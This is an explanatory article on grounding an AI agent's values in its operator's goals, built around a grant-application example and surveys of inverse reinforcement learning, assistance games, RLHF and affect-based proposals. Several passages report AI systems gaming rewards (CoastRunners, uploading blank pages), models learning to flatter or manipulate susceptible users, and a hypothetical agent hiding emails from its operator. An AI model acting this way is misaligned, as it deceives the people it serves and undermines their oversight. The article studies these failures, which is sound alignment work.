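# How to ground an AI agent's values in its operators' goals without relying on stated preferences

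## What grounding an agent's values means

Grounding an AI agent's values means basing what it pursues on its operator's actual goals, without depending on the operator to say what they are. An AI agent is a software system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it to pursue a goal, such as a program that books travel or maintains a company's code. Its operator is the person or organisation it acts for. AI alignment is the field that tries to make such systems behave in keeping with people's goals and values. Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, call these people the agent's "human operators". According to *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), research has tended to deal with a single operator at a time.

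### The grant application

Suppose a researcher gives an assistant agent one instruction on Monday, to get the grant application out by Friday. The agent can draft text, fill in forms, send reminders and see what she does on her computer. She also lets it read her watch, which records her pulse and sleep. By Wednesday she is exhausted, but when the agent asks how she is, she says she is fine. She drifts to news sites for an hour at a time. When the agent offers her two drafts, she approves the one that pleases her, which praises her earlier work, without looking at the budget.

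Her words point to the Friday deadline, with no allowance for her condition. Her browsing, if it counts as a choice, suggests that she would rather read the news than finish the application. She tends to approve flattering prose, and her short nights suggest that she needs sleep and perhaps a later deadline. An agent that followed only one of these signals would chase her at midnight, assemble a news digest, add more praise or lock the laptop. The following week, she would probably say that she had wanted a sound application with a real chance of funding and had not wanted to fall ill over it, though that is also a guess.

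In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things an agent could align with, and they differ in the applicant's case. Her instruction is to submit by Friday. She surely intends the application to be complete and competitive, though a half-empty form would satisfy the instruction. Her revealed preference, the one her behavior shows, is for the news. Her informed preference is what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts, such as that this funder grants extensions. Sleep is in her interest. Values, as Gabriel uses the term, concern what the agent morally ought to do according to her or society, and here they might require it to leave out an exaggerated claim about her pilot results.

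### What a short objective leaves out

Many agents acquire their behaviour through reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, receives a number after each one, and adjusts what it does so as to collect more. The rule that assigns the numbers is the reward function. In the usual notation, which Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, set out, the agent looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing an action in each situation, that makes the expected value of

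r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

as large as possible. Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that usually makes later rewards count for less. A designer can write a plain goal in this form by paying out only when the agent reaches it. For the grant, the reward could be 1 when the funder's website confirms receipt before Friday midnight and 0 at every other moment.

That reward function omits the budget, the truth of the claims, the chance of funding and the operator's health. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse the effects of such omissions in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a human values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The robot's objective includes only some of these attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimisation settles, every omitted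 attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because as long as any of it remains, the robot can raise its score by giving up a little of it for a little more of an included attribute.

Their worked example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The best attainable total is 20, with 5 of each. Suppose the designer puts only revenue and engagement into the objective. The system then pushes those two to about 7.1 each, and if the others can fall to zero, the total is 14.1. The total of all four rises for a while, levels off and then falls. This result depends on the attributes competing for the same resource and on an agent that keeps optimising, so it hardly applies to a spell-checker. It fits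 the grant example quite well, because the operator has limited time that week and can't spend the same hour on both sleep and the application.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) treats the problem of writing down everything an operator wants as a question of information. If she conveys her preferences in a message of k bits, the objective that the agent builds from the message can hold at most k bits of information about those preferences. "Get the grant application out by Friday" has 39 characters, or roughly 300 bits in ordinary computer text. Anything else the agent gets right about her has to come from further evidence about her or from assumptions about what people generally want. Proposals that begin with drives and feelings are largely about where to get that evidence and those assumptions.

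Reward hacking is scoring well on the reward function in a way that its designer did not intend. Gabriel gives the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent that had learned to maximise its score circled endlessly to collect points and never finished the race. An agent with the receipt-based reward above could upload blank pages on Tuesday. Replacing the written rule with one learned from the operator's approvals does not remove the problem. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) points out that a learned reward function is often just another proxy for what the designer had in mind. The agent would learn to please the operator, which does not guarantee that the submission would satisfy the funder's reviewers.

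Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy is unhackable if raising the expected score on it can never lower the expected score on the true reward. They show that, across all possible policies, including ones that choose partly at random, this holds only if one of the two reward functions is constant, meaning it gives the same number whatever happens. Almost any useful proxy is therefore hackable in principle. However, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that hackability alone does not determine whether the resulting agent will do good or harm.

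### Preferences, drives and feelings

A stated preference is what a person says she wants, in an instruction, a survey answer or a rating. The operator's instruction, her "fine" and her approval of the flattering draft are all stated preferences. A revealed preference is what her choices suggest she wants, on some assumption about how she chooses. The standard assumption in economics is that people pick whatever they expect to satisfy them best, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains. Her hour on the news sites fits that assumption poorly. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such browsing to eating through a bowl of potato chips at a party. The guest may be hoping that the host will move the bowl, in which case a host who refills it has misread her.

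Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct preferences out of reasons and values, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that they do some of this while interacting with AI systems. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) uses an example from negotiation theory that shows how a preference can serve a deeper aim. Two friends are choosing a restaurant, and one asks for Indian food and the other for Italian. If the first really wants spice and the second noodles, a Thai restaurant suits them both. Similarly, the operator may say "by Friday" because she wants money for her laboratory.

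She also has lower-level states that she did not choose. A drive is a built-in tendency to seek or avoid something, present before any particular goal has formed. For example, the pull towards sleep that she feels on Wednesday does not come from her work on the grant. (Researchers who model such states mathematically often use "drive" to mean the size of a bodily deficit.) A homeostatic variable is a quantity that an organism or machine acts to keep near a target value or range, called its set point. Her blood sugar and body temperature are homeostatic variables, and Moerland and colleagues treat a robot's energy level as a close counterpart. Allostasis is regulation ahead of a need, which can include moving the set point. For example, her body might hold her blood pressure above its usual level on Thursday afternoon to prepare for a long night.

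Affect is feeling in its simplest form. Researchers commonly describe it along two dimensions, valence and arousal. *The Influences of Emotion on Learning and Memory* describes valence as ranging from pleasure to displeasure and arousal from calm to high activation. The operator's dread at two in the morning has negative valence and high arousal. The small lift she gets from the flattering draft is positive and probably mild. Interoception is sensing one's own bodily state, as when she notices that her eyes are heavy. People also use the word for an artificial system's readings of its own condition, such as remaining battery or memory. Interoceptive signals need interpreting. Sennesh and Ramstead point out that a person can attribute a raised heart rate to romantic attraction or to exercise, depending on what she believes is going on. Similarly, a raised heart rate on the operator's watch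 could just as easily come from climbing stairs as from stress about the deadline.

Drives, feelings and goals are distinct, though easy to confuse. Suppose it is evening and an operator has not eaten since noon. Hunger, as a drive, is the state of motivation that comes from a lack of energy. *Humans have a basic physical and psychological need to move the body* distinguishes that state from the sensation of being hungry. The unpleasantness of the sensation is affect, and her plan to cook dinner at nine is a goal. Each can occur without the others. Part of the body's response to an energy deficit, such as spending less energy, never reaches awareness, according to *Conscious and unconscious processes in vision and homeostasis*. She can also feel hungry and decide to work through it, or plan a dinner while full. So an agent with a perfect reading of her blood sugar would know that she was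 running low, but not whether to order a sandwich or leave her alone until nine.

### Three senses of grounding

"Grounding" can refer to three different designs. In one, the agent treats the operator's drives and feelings as evidence of her goals. The agent has no fatigue of its own, but it uses her dread and lack of sleep, alongside her instruction, to infer what she is trying to achieve and what she would regret.

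A different design gives the agent drives of its own. The agent might act to keep several internal quantities within range, or have something like curiosity or attachment built in from the start. These drives don't guarantee that the operator's state matters to the agent. Moerland and colleagues make the same distinction between an agent's own emotions, the subject of their survey, and human emotion as a teaching signal. They report an experiment by Broekens in which people's emotional feedback sped up an agent's learning in a simple grid world, but they found little other work on such feedback and doubted whether emotion would be a workable channel for it.

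Coupling makes the operator's need the agent's own need. If the operator were exhausted, a variable that the agent regulates in itself would fall into deficit, and the agent would act to reduce that deficit, much as a robot returns to its charger when its battery is low.

These designs go wrong in different ways. An agent that relies on evidence of the operator's goals can be misled by it. An agent with its own drives can satisfy them without advancing the grant application. A coupled agent acts on a measurement of the operator's need, and it might improve that measurement by hiding the funder's emails from her. Coupling also doesn't settle how her need for rest relates to her goal of winning the grant, which is what she asked for help with.

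### Five positions

The proposals fall into five positions. The first is to infer preferences from better evidence. The agent starts out unsure of what the operator wants and learns it from her behaviour, as in the three principles of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which Sarma and Hay restate. The second, from Sennesh and Ramstead, is to have the agent model what the operator feels and the bodily states that underlie the feeling. The third is to give the agent goals with target ranges, so that it keeps several quantities near their set points instead of maximising one. This idea has roots in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014), which defines primary rewards as outcomes that fulfil physiological needs. The fourth, which Sarma and Hay favour, is to build in human-like drives, modelled on the emotional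 systems that humans share with other mammals. The fifth is to give the agent needs that it can meet only by meeting the operator's.

The positions do not each match a single sense of grounding. Sarma and Hay, for instance, want mammalian drives at the core of the agent's initial goals, but they also want the agent to refine those goals by watching people, so the drives are partly a first guess about human values.

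### Serving the operator and caring about people

An agent can serve its operator faithfully and still treat other people badly. Suppose it correctly recognizes that she is exhausted and shifts the unfinished sections to a junior co-applicant, who then works through the night. This serves both her goals and her health. Gabriel illustrates the general point with theft, which may be in a person's interest even though she has no right to commit it, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) concludes that there must at least be limits on what users can get AI systems to do to other people. An agent that cared equally about everyone might instead fail its operator, for example by deciding that a rival laboratory deserved the money more and letting the deadline pass, and few people would knowingly hire such an assistant.

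Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore treat alignment with one person and alignment with many as separate problems. In both, they would replace preference satisfaction with standards suited to the agent's social role. The difference between one person and many matters when judging proposals about drives and feelings, because a model of one woman's fatigue contains no information about her co-applicant, and a built-in disposition to care for others does not by itself direct that care to her in particular. It also matters when the operator is an organisation. If the university's grants office ran the agent, the office would have a deadline and a budget but no pulse to measure, and someone would have to decide whose feelings counted as the office's.

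## Inferring an operator's preferences from statements, choices and ratings

Almost every operator leaves evidence of what they want. A grants office, for example, has a written request, a record of past decisions and staff who can rate a draft. The availability of this evidence is part of the appeal of keeping preferences as the target and improving the evidence about them. In the grant example, each signal misled the agent because the agent took it at face value. A colleague who knew that tired people drift to news sites and that applicants like praise could use the same signals to come fairly close to what the operator wanted. On this view, the agent can still serve her preferences, but it needs a better account of how they turn into words, clicks and approvals.

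*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) supports this view by comparing an AI agent with an employee. Employees have their own desires, so an employer has to find incentives that align those desires with the employer's. An artificial agent has no such desires, and its misalignment comes entirely from missing information. If people could describe the correct reward function, they could program it in. The approach also leaves the operator in charge, since an agent that pursued her good without regard to what she wanted would have to get its idea of her good from someone else. Even critics such as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the standard economic assumption about choice wildly successful.

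### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning takes a record of someone's behaviour and infers the reward function she seems to be pursuing. Ordinary reinforcement learning goes the other way, from a reward function to behaviour. Ng and Russell gave the standard statement of the inverse problem in 2000. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts, they wanted the reward function rather than just a copy of the behaviour because it is often a much shorter description. It also carries over to new situations. For example, the operator's reasons for filling in one funder's spreadsheet still apply when the next funder uses a web form, where a copy of her keystrokes would be useless.

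The algorithm begins with a description of the situation: the states the operator can be in, the actions open to her and where each action leads. It also needs a set of candidate reward functions and a behavioural model, which predicts how a person with a given reward function would act. The most common model is Boltzmann rationality, or noisy rationality, in which better actions are more likely but never certain:

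P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

If β is zero, she acts at random, and when β is large, she almost always takes the best action. The algorithm compares these predictions with what she did and favours the reward functions that made her behaviour likely.

Suppose the agent considers two hypotheses about what the operator wants and gives each a 50% probability. She may want to win the money, in which case an hour on the budget is worth 2 to her and an hour on the summary is worth 1. Or she may mainly want to impress her head of department, who will read only the summary, in which case the values are reversed. With β at 1, she works on the budget 73% of the time if she wants the money and 27% of the time if she wants to impress. After seeing her spend one hour on the budget, the agent therefore assigns a 73% probability to her wanting the money. After three such hours in a row, the probability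 rises to 95%.

Several reward functions can fit the same behaviour. One that gives 0 everywhere, for example, makes all actions equally good, so it fits anything a perfectly rational person does. Ng and Russell dealt with this ambiguity by choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Noisy rationality has mostly replaced that method. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, point out that if the noisy model is exactly right, every reward function that fits the operator's full pattern of behaviour ranks all possible policies in the same order, so the remaining ambiguity is harmless.

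Much recent work tries to improve either the evidence about people's preferences or the model of how people produce that evidence. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot requests extra demonstrations to clarify what the earlier ones left unclear. The method gives the two sets different rationality parameters because a person attends to different things when answering a targeted request. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that the person's behaviour stays fixed, which would suit an applicant who has never written for this funder and is still finding out what works.

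### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning on its own. First, a robot that learns someone's goals by watching her in the morning could end up wanting coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximising her reward. Second, the method assumes she acts efficiently, as if no one were watching, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone how to make it. A good teacher slows down, explains, and shows where the spare beans are.

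Their alternative, now usually called an assistance game, has two players who share one reward function. The human knows the function's parameters, θ, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution over them. Because the robot's payoff is the human's actual reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without anyone having to program in either behavior.

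One of their examples shows that the best way to teach a robot one's preferences can differ from the best way to work alone. A person values paperclips at θ each and staples at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, she slightly prefers paperclips, and working alone she would make two of them, worth 1.04 to her. A robot that initially treated every θ as equally likely would infer a fairly strong preference and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but a robot that infers she is nearly indifferent makes 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore does best by making one of each, which slightly misstates her preference but shows the robot how weak it is.

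The same uncertainty gives the agent a reason to defer. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can carry out its plan, switch itself off, or put the plan to a person who may stop it. Suppose the grant agent wants to submit the application on Thursday without the operator reviewing it again. It thinks there is a 60% chance that submitting is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Submitting is then worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Asking her is worth 6 if she always judges correctly, because she would allow a good plan and stop a bad one. If she misjudges 30% of the time, asking is still worth 3, but at 40% it is worth 2, the same as submitting. Asking also has no advantage if the agent is certain that the plan is good, since it would then expect her to change the outcome only by mistake. So the incentive to defer depends on the agent staying unsure and on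 the operator being a reasonably good judge of her own interests.

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in toy settings with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, where an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to place almost no blocks, apparently because most of its early guesses were wrong and reduced its reward. The AssistanceZero algorithm uses a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next moves, and a separate search procedure uses those predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

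With a simulated builder, the AssistanceZero assistant placed about 26% of the house and cut the builder's actions from about 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert placed about 3%. Real players rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed that the assistant removed the remaining misplaced blocks after they broke one or two. However, each player could see the target house as a transparent blueprint laid over the game. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can infer a complicated goal from someone who knows exactly what it is, but the grant applicant on Wednesday doesn't know their goal that precisely. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their method with full training on human ratings, because raters would struggle to judge single moves such as a step to the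 left.

A result from July 2026 supports the idea that the agent should treat some actions as messages. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) study a person and a robot stacking blocks into one of two shapes. At one point, the only efficient move towards the shape the person wants is to place a block at the side, while the other shape allows either a side or a top placement. A robot that assumes she is just working efficiently will treat a side placement as twice as likely under her shape. If it initially gave her shape probability b, its new probability is 2b/(1 + b), which is below one half when b is below one third. In that case, the robot finishes the wrong shape whatever she does, and making her more rational doesn't help.

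Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy is for the robot to assume that the person knows how a naive robot would respond and chooses her move accordingly. Placing a block to the side then identifies the shape she wants at once, whatever the robot believed before. This works in tasks where each goal can have its own distinguishing action. Earlier researchers had worried that such a robot would go wrong if the person was not trying to signal anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that the robot is at least more responsive to what she does. This answer is convincing for the block task, but a tired applicant leaves many traces on her computer that she never meant as instructions. Larger games also remain hard to solve, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that computing the best pair of strategies is intractable in general.

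### Behaviour and interests

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, contrast revealed preferences with normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. They name five conditions that tend to make the two differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose benefits and harms come at different times. All five apply when the operator browses the news on Wednesday instead of working on her grant application. She keeps the form's default settings, the budget rules are complicated, she may be new to this funder, news sites compete for her attention, and the pleasure of browsing comes two days before the harm.

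Beshears and colleagues still treat choices as evidence of preferences. They recommend, among other things, looking at decisions people make actively, what they choose once they have experience, and what they would choose if well informed. An agent could do some of this by asking the operator to pick a budget option instead of letting her accept the default, or by giving more weight to how she handled her last three applications than to how she is handling this one. But her behaviour doesn't determine which of her choices deserve more weight, so someone has to decide that.

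Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of the point. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, where the planner is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour and so includes all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. Suppose the agent has watched the operator so long that it can predict her every action, including that on Wednesday afternoon she will browse instead of writing. These three accounts of her all make that prediction:

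| Account of the operator | Reward for browsing | Reward for writing | How she chooses | What an agent should do for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward | Bring more news |
| Perverse | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower reward | Block the news sites |
| Habitual | 0 | 0 | Browses regardless of reward | Nothing in particular |

The construction extends to everything she does. The rational account assigns a reward of 1 to the action she takes in each situation and 0 to every other action, so a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward reproduces her behaviour exactly. If the sign of every reward is reversed, a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward behaves the same way. The habitual account sets every reward to 0 and uses a planner that outputs her behaviour whatever the reward is. More observation can't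 separate the three accounts because they agree in every situation. The habitual planner works with any reward function, so behaviour alone can't rule out any of them.

Preferring the simplest account would not rule out the three above. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an account. Any account of the operator contains enough information to generate her behaviour, because applying the planner to the reward function produces it. So no account can be much shorter than a bare description of her behaviour. Each of the three adds only a few lines to that description, so they are all among the shortest available. A realistic account would also have to specify how flattery sways her, how fatigue affects her and how heavily she discounts next week. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without claiming a proof, that this makes it longer.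 Preferring realistic accounts would still leave a difficulty, because each one has a counterpart of about the same length in which the planner and the reward are both reversed.

The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, and "reasonable" has no agreed definition. People also infer each other's preferences constantly and often agree with one another, so the result doesn't show that inference is hopeless. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people bring shared assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they are likely to go wrong. An agent would need these assumptions built in, because it cannot learn them by watching people.

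### Modest assumptions about error

An agent can rule out implausible accounts of an operator's behaviour, such as that she always acts against her own goals, by assuming that she usually does what serves them, with some known kinds of error. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, under certain conditions, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the gap between the assumed model of the person and her real behaviour. Under those conditions, a better model of human error tightens the limit on how wrong the inferred reward can be.

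The main condition is, roughly, that raising the reward for an option never makes a person less inclined to choose it. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate improved. Hong and colleagues found the expected pattern in simple grid worlds and in a game about landing a spacecraft, using both simulated biases and data from real players. They also found that, in the worst case, an agent can infer a badly wrong reward when a person's behaviour differs only slightly from the model, if the differences occur at exactly the actions the agent observes. They consider this unlikely in practice because the errors would have to be adversarially chosen. Their analysis also assumes that only one reward function best fits the data, so it does not address the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

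Skalse and Abate tested the reply more severely by asking which small errors in the model an algorithm can tolerate. They found that it can tolerate mistakes about β, the amount of noise in her choices, but not even small mistakes about how much she discounts the future. Suppose the agent assumes that she values a reward one step away at 0.9 of its immediate value. Add to her reward function a reward of 0.9X for opening the budget file and a penalty of X for closing it one step later. For a person who discounts at 0.9, the two cancel, so her behaviour would be the same for every X. If she actually discounts at 0.95, they leave a net penalty of 0.05X, which has no upper limit because X can be any size. An algorithm with the wrong discount rate can therefore settle on a reward function nearly unrelated to hers. The same holds when the agent is slightly wrong about the consequences of her actions.

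These results show that the inference isn't guaranteed to work, but they don't show that it typically goes badly. Skalse and Abate allow that restricting the set of possible reward functions might avoid some of the failures. But estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, and the grant example largely concerns a trade-off between Wednesday and Friday. Experiments in *Human irrationality* (2021) point to the same weakness. Inference suffered far more from assuming the wrong kind of irrationality than from the irrationality itself. In one grid world, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because she can't see a larger one further off. A robot that assumes ordinary noisy rationality concludes that she doesn't care for the larger one.

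Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, examine what happens when a person misperceives her own results. Suppose an operator tries several opening paragraphs on colleagues. They like her favourite 40% of the time and are lukewarm otherwise, but she mistakes half of the lukewarm reactions for approval, so she believes they like it 70% of the time. Someone without this bias, whose colleagues really like it 70% of the time, would make the same choices with the same probabilities. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can never tell these two people apart just by watching them.

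Intervention helps with confirmation bias, in which a person discounts bad news more heavily the surer she is. If an observer arranges a long enough run of failures, an unbiased person gives up on her favourite option, but a person with strong confirmation bias keeps using it. The test can fail when the bias doesn't depend on her beliefs. For example, someone who overlooks some successes but never misreads a failure responds to the run just as an unbiased person would. An operator might also object to an assistant that sabotaged her work to find out how she thinks. The modest assumptions therefore make it possible again to infer preferences where designers know the kind of error and can check the result, as with a person steering a robot arm. They offer much less assurance for a tired person making a decision she has never made before. Sennesh and Ramstead suggest that affect might supply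 some of the missing constraint.

### Training on ratings

Most AI assistants learn their operators' preferences in a more direct way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers and pick the better one. A reward model then learns to give each answer a score, so that the chance of a person choosing answer A over answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

A lead of one point corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons. The assistant is then trained to produce high-scoring answers. The scoring uses the same noisy-rationality model, applied to a choice between two texts instead of a course of action. Comparisons are especially useful because people can often recognise a good answer, such as a persuasive summary of their project, that they could neither write nor describe in advance.

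The method treats mistakes as noise that averages out over many comparisons, but a taste for praise doesn't average out. If raters choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal drafts 60% of the time, more ratings only make the reward model converge on valuing flattery at about 0.4 points, and training then pushes the assistant to flatter. The grant operator's approval of the flattering draft would have the same effect. Laidlaw and colleagues add that training for a high score on a single reply discourages the assistant from asking her what she meant. The effect can also reinforce itself because, according to Biechy and colleagues, an assistant that mirrors a user's beliefs withholds the evidence that might have changed them.

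Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate users into giving good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. This would make the problem hard to spot in an average score. The 2% figure shows how selective the behaviour can become, but it isn't an estimate for any real product because the users were simulated.

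A milder version reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it had made the model excessively agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists as one likely cause a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in the company's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

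Flattery is common outside such episodes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when the user described deceiving someone. Participants in their experiments rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. This makes the problem harder to fix by collecting more ratings, because the people giving the ratings are the ones being flattered.

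Some remedies keep the ratings and change how the training uses them. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts how rational each judgement is assumed to be, so that a rating probably shaped by a bias counts for less, while one from a rater who avoided the bias keeps full weight. Laidlaw and colleagues instead propose training language models in assistance games. A separate model with a full description of the task would judge the outcome, so the assistant would get no reward for fooling the simulated user. In the grant example, this model could check the budget against the funder's rules even if the operator had never opened the budget. Someone would still have to write the task description, and it would have to include what the operator cares about.

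### Other values and social roles

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes that an agent could use the values it already knows to infer others. People care about many outcomes that they never have occasion to act on, but their values support one another, which makes such inferences possible. For example, De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would rather not find a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. He infers this from the fact that people generally value their health and a scorpion threatens it.

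In de Font-Reaulx's scheme, the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other things the person values. Suppose that winning a grant is worth 100 to the operator, and that a sound application has a 25% chance of winning if the funder considers it. If the funder rejects late applications, meeting the Friday deadline is worth 25. If the funder grants extensions freely, meeting the deadline is worth nothing, and the agent should suggest asking for an extension. An ordinary reward function that only gave points for submitting by Friday could not reflect this change. However, the calculation depends on accurate starting values and assumes that the operator's values fit together rationally. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what an agent should do when a value rests on a false belief, as when someone is happy to smoke because she thinks it is harmless.

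His proposal keeps the operator's preferences as the target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the target itself. They use the name "preferentist" for a cluster of four theses:

- People's behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- Rational agency consists in maximising expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
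- An AI system is aligned with one person when it acts to satisfy her preferences as fully as possible.
- An AI system is aligned with many people when it does the same for their preferences added together.

They dispute the claim about behaviour by citing the systematic errors described above, and add that some values may have no common scale. If the operator has no fixed rate at which she would trade her health for her laboratory's income, any rate an algorithm reports for her is false. They also deny that rationality requires a single consistent ranking of all outcomes, so designers could build tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent only within a particular task. It is unclear which preferences an agent serving one person should satisfy, because that person's preferences change over time and differ between contexts. Adding up many people's preferences can mix up what they want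 for themselves with what they think is right, and it fits poorly with the many different ways people use AI.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose standards based on a system's role, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. For a general assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. The grant operator might reasonably expect such an assistant to check the budget even if she never asked, to tell her when a claim goes beyond her results, and to avoid winning her approval with compliments. Her colleagues and the funder would also have a say in the standards. Flattery would then fall short of the standards however highly she rates it, so the agent wouldn't have to prove that she secretly dislikes it.

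In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They report that most never define values and still lean heavily on preferences as a stand-in. They warn that this can reduce complex, culturally situated ideas to a choice between two options. They also worry that as developers replace human raters with AI judges and synthetic data, people will lose other ways of contesting the values that go into a model. The review does not test whether systems built on role-based standards serve people better than those built on preferences.

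Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward function suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale, and placing blocks in Minecraft is a fair example. A defender of preferences can also reply that a good assistant finds out what its operator wants, so an agent in that role still has to infer her preferences. Standards limit the harm when that inference fails, because an agent that misjudges the operator's wishes would still check the budget and tell her the truth about it. But standards are general by design. They could require the agent to ask her on Wednesday evening whether she would rather sleep or finish the draft, but they would not specify how far to trust her answer.

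## Modelling what the operator feels

When the grant applicant says on Wednesday that she is fine, an agent that knows only her words and choices has little reason to doubt her. A friend in the room would also hear how she said it. In a May 2025 paper, Sennesh and Ramstead propose putting agents in something like the friend's position. They argue that an agent can align with people only if it models how their feelings arise and the bodily facts underlying those feelings. They call this approach affectivist, after a movement in psychology that explains thought and behaviour through affect.

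### The affectivist argument

The argument starts from the claim that behaviour reflects both beliefs and values. An operator who never opens the budget may not care whether it adds up, or she may believe that the grants office has already checked it. According to Sennesh and Ramstead, a person's values depend only on how things actually are, but her actions also depend on how she thinks they are. An observer who doesn't know how she forms her beliefs therefore can't infer her values from her actions. The planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof already covers false beliefs, and Sennesh and Ramstead cite that proof as one of the obstacles they hope to overcome.

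Sennesh and Ramstead argue that asking the applicant doesn't fill the gap, because self-report is a poor measure of what people prefer. They cite Beshears and colleagues, a slightly odd choice, since the five warning signs in that paper concern choices, such as accepting a default, more than answers to questions. The claim is plausible for the applicant, who has reasons to say she is fine even if she isn't. But Sennesh and Ramstead don't estimate how often self-reports are wrong or by how much. They are also brief about training on ratings. They write that it suits narrow uses that the training data covers, but that it only replaces the reward function with human raters.

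Sennesh and Ramstead would have the agent model the process by which people evaluate anything, which they identify with affect. They read the evidence of recent decades as pointing to affect as the core evaluative process, at work throughout the brain. An older picture in psychology had two evaluators, a rational one that worked out consequences and an emotional one that repeated whatever had worked before. Sennesh and Ramstead take the view that affect underlies reasoning about value from the philosopher Peter Railton, whose *At the core of our capacity to act for a reason* (2017) connects the affective system with learning and control that use a model of the world. The operator's unease about an exaggerated claim would then be part of her judgement that the claim should go, whereas the older picture might treat it as interference.

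Their account of motivation comes from the affective gradient hypothesis, which the psychologist Amitai Shenhav proposed in 2024. Under this hypothesis, the slopes of an affective landscape guide all motivated behaviour, and higher ground feels better. Reading the news on Wednesday would be a step uphill for the operator, even if finishing the budget would eventually feel better still.

The remaining premise is that affect has its sensory basis in interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state. People make decisions based on beliefs about the condition of their own bodies, and signals from their internal organs constrain those beliefs. Sennesh and Ramstead conclude that an aligned agent must represent people's affective states and the bodily facts that ground them.

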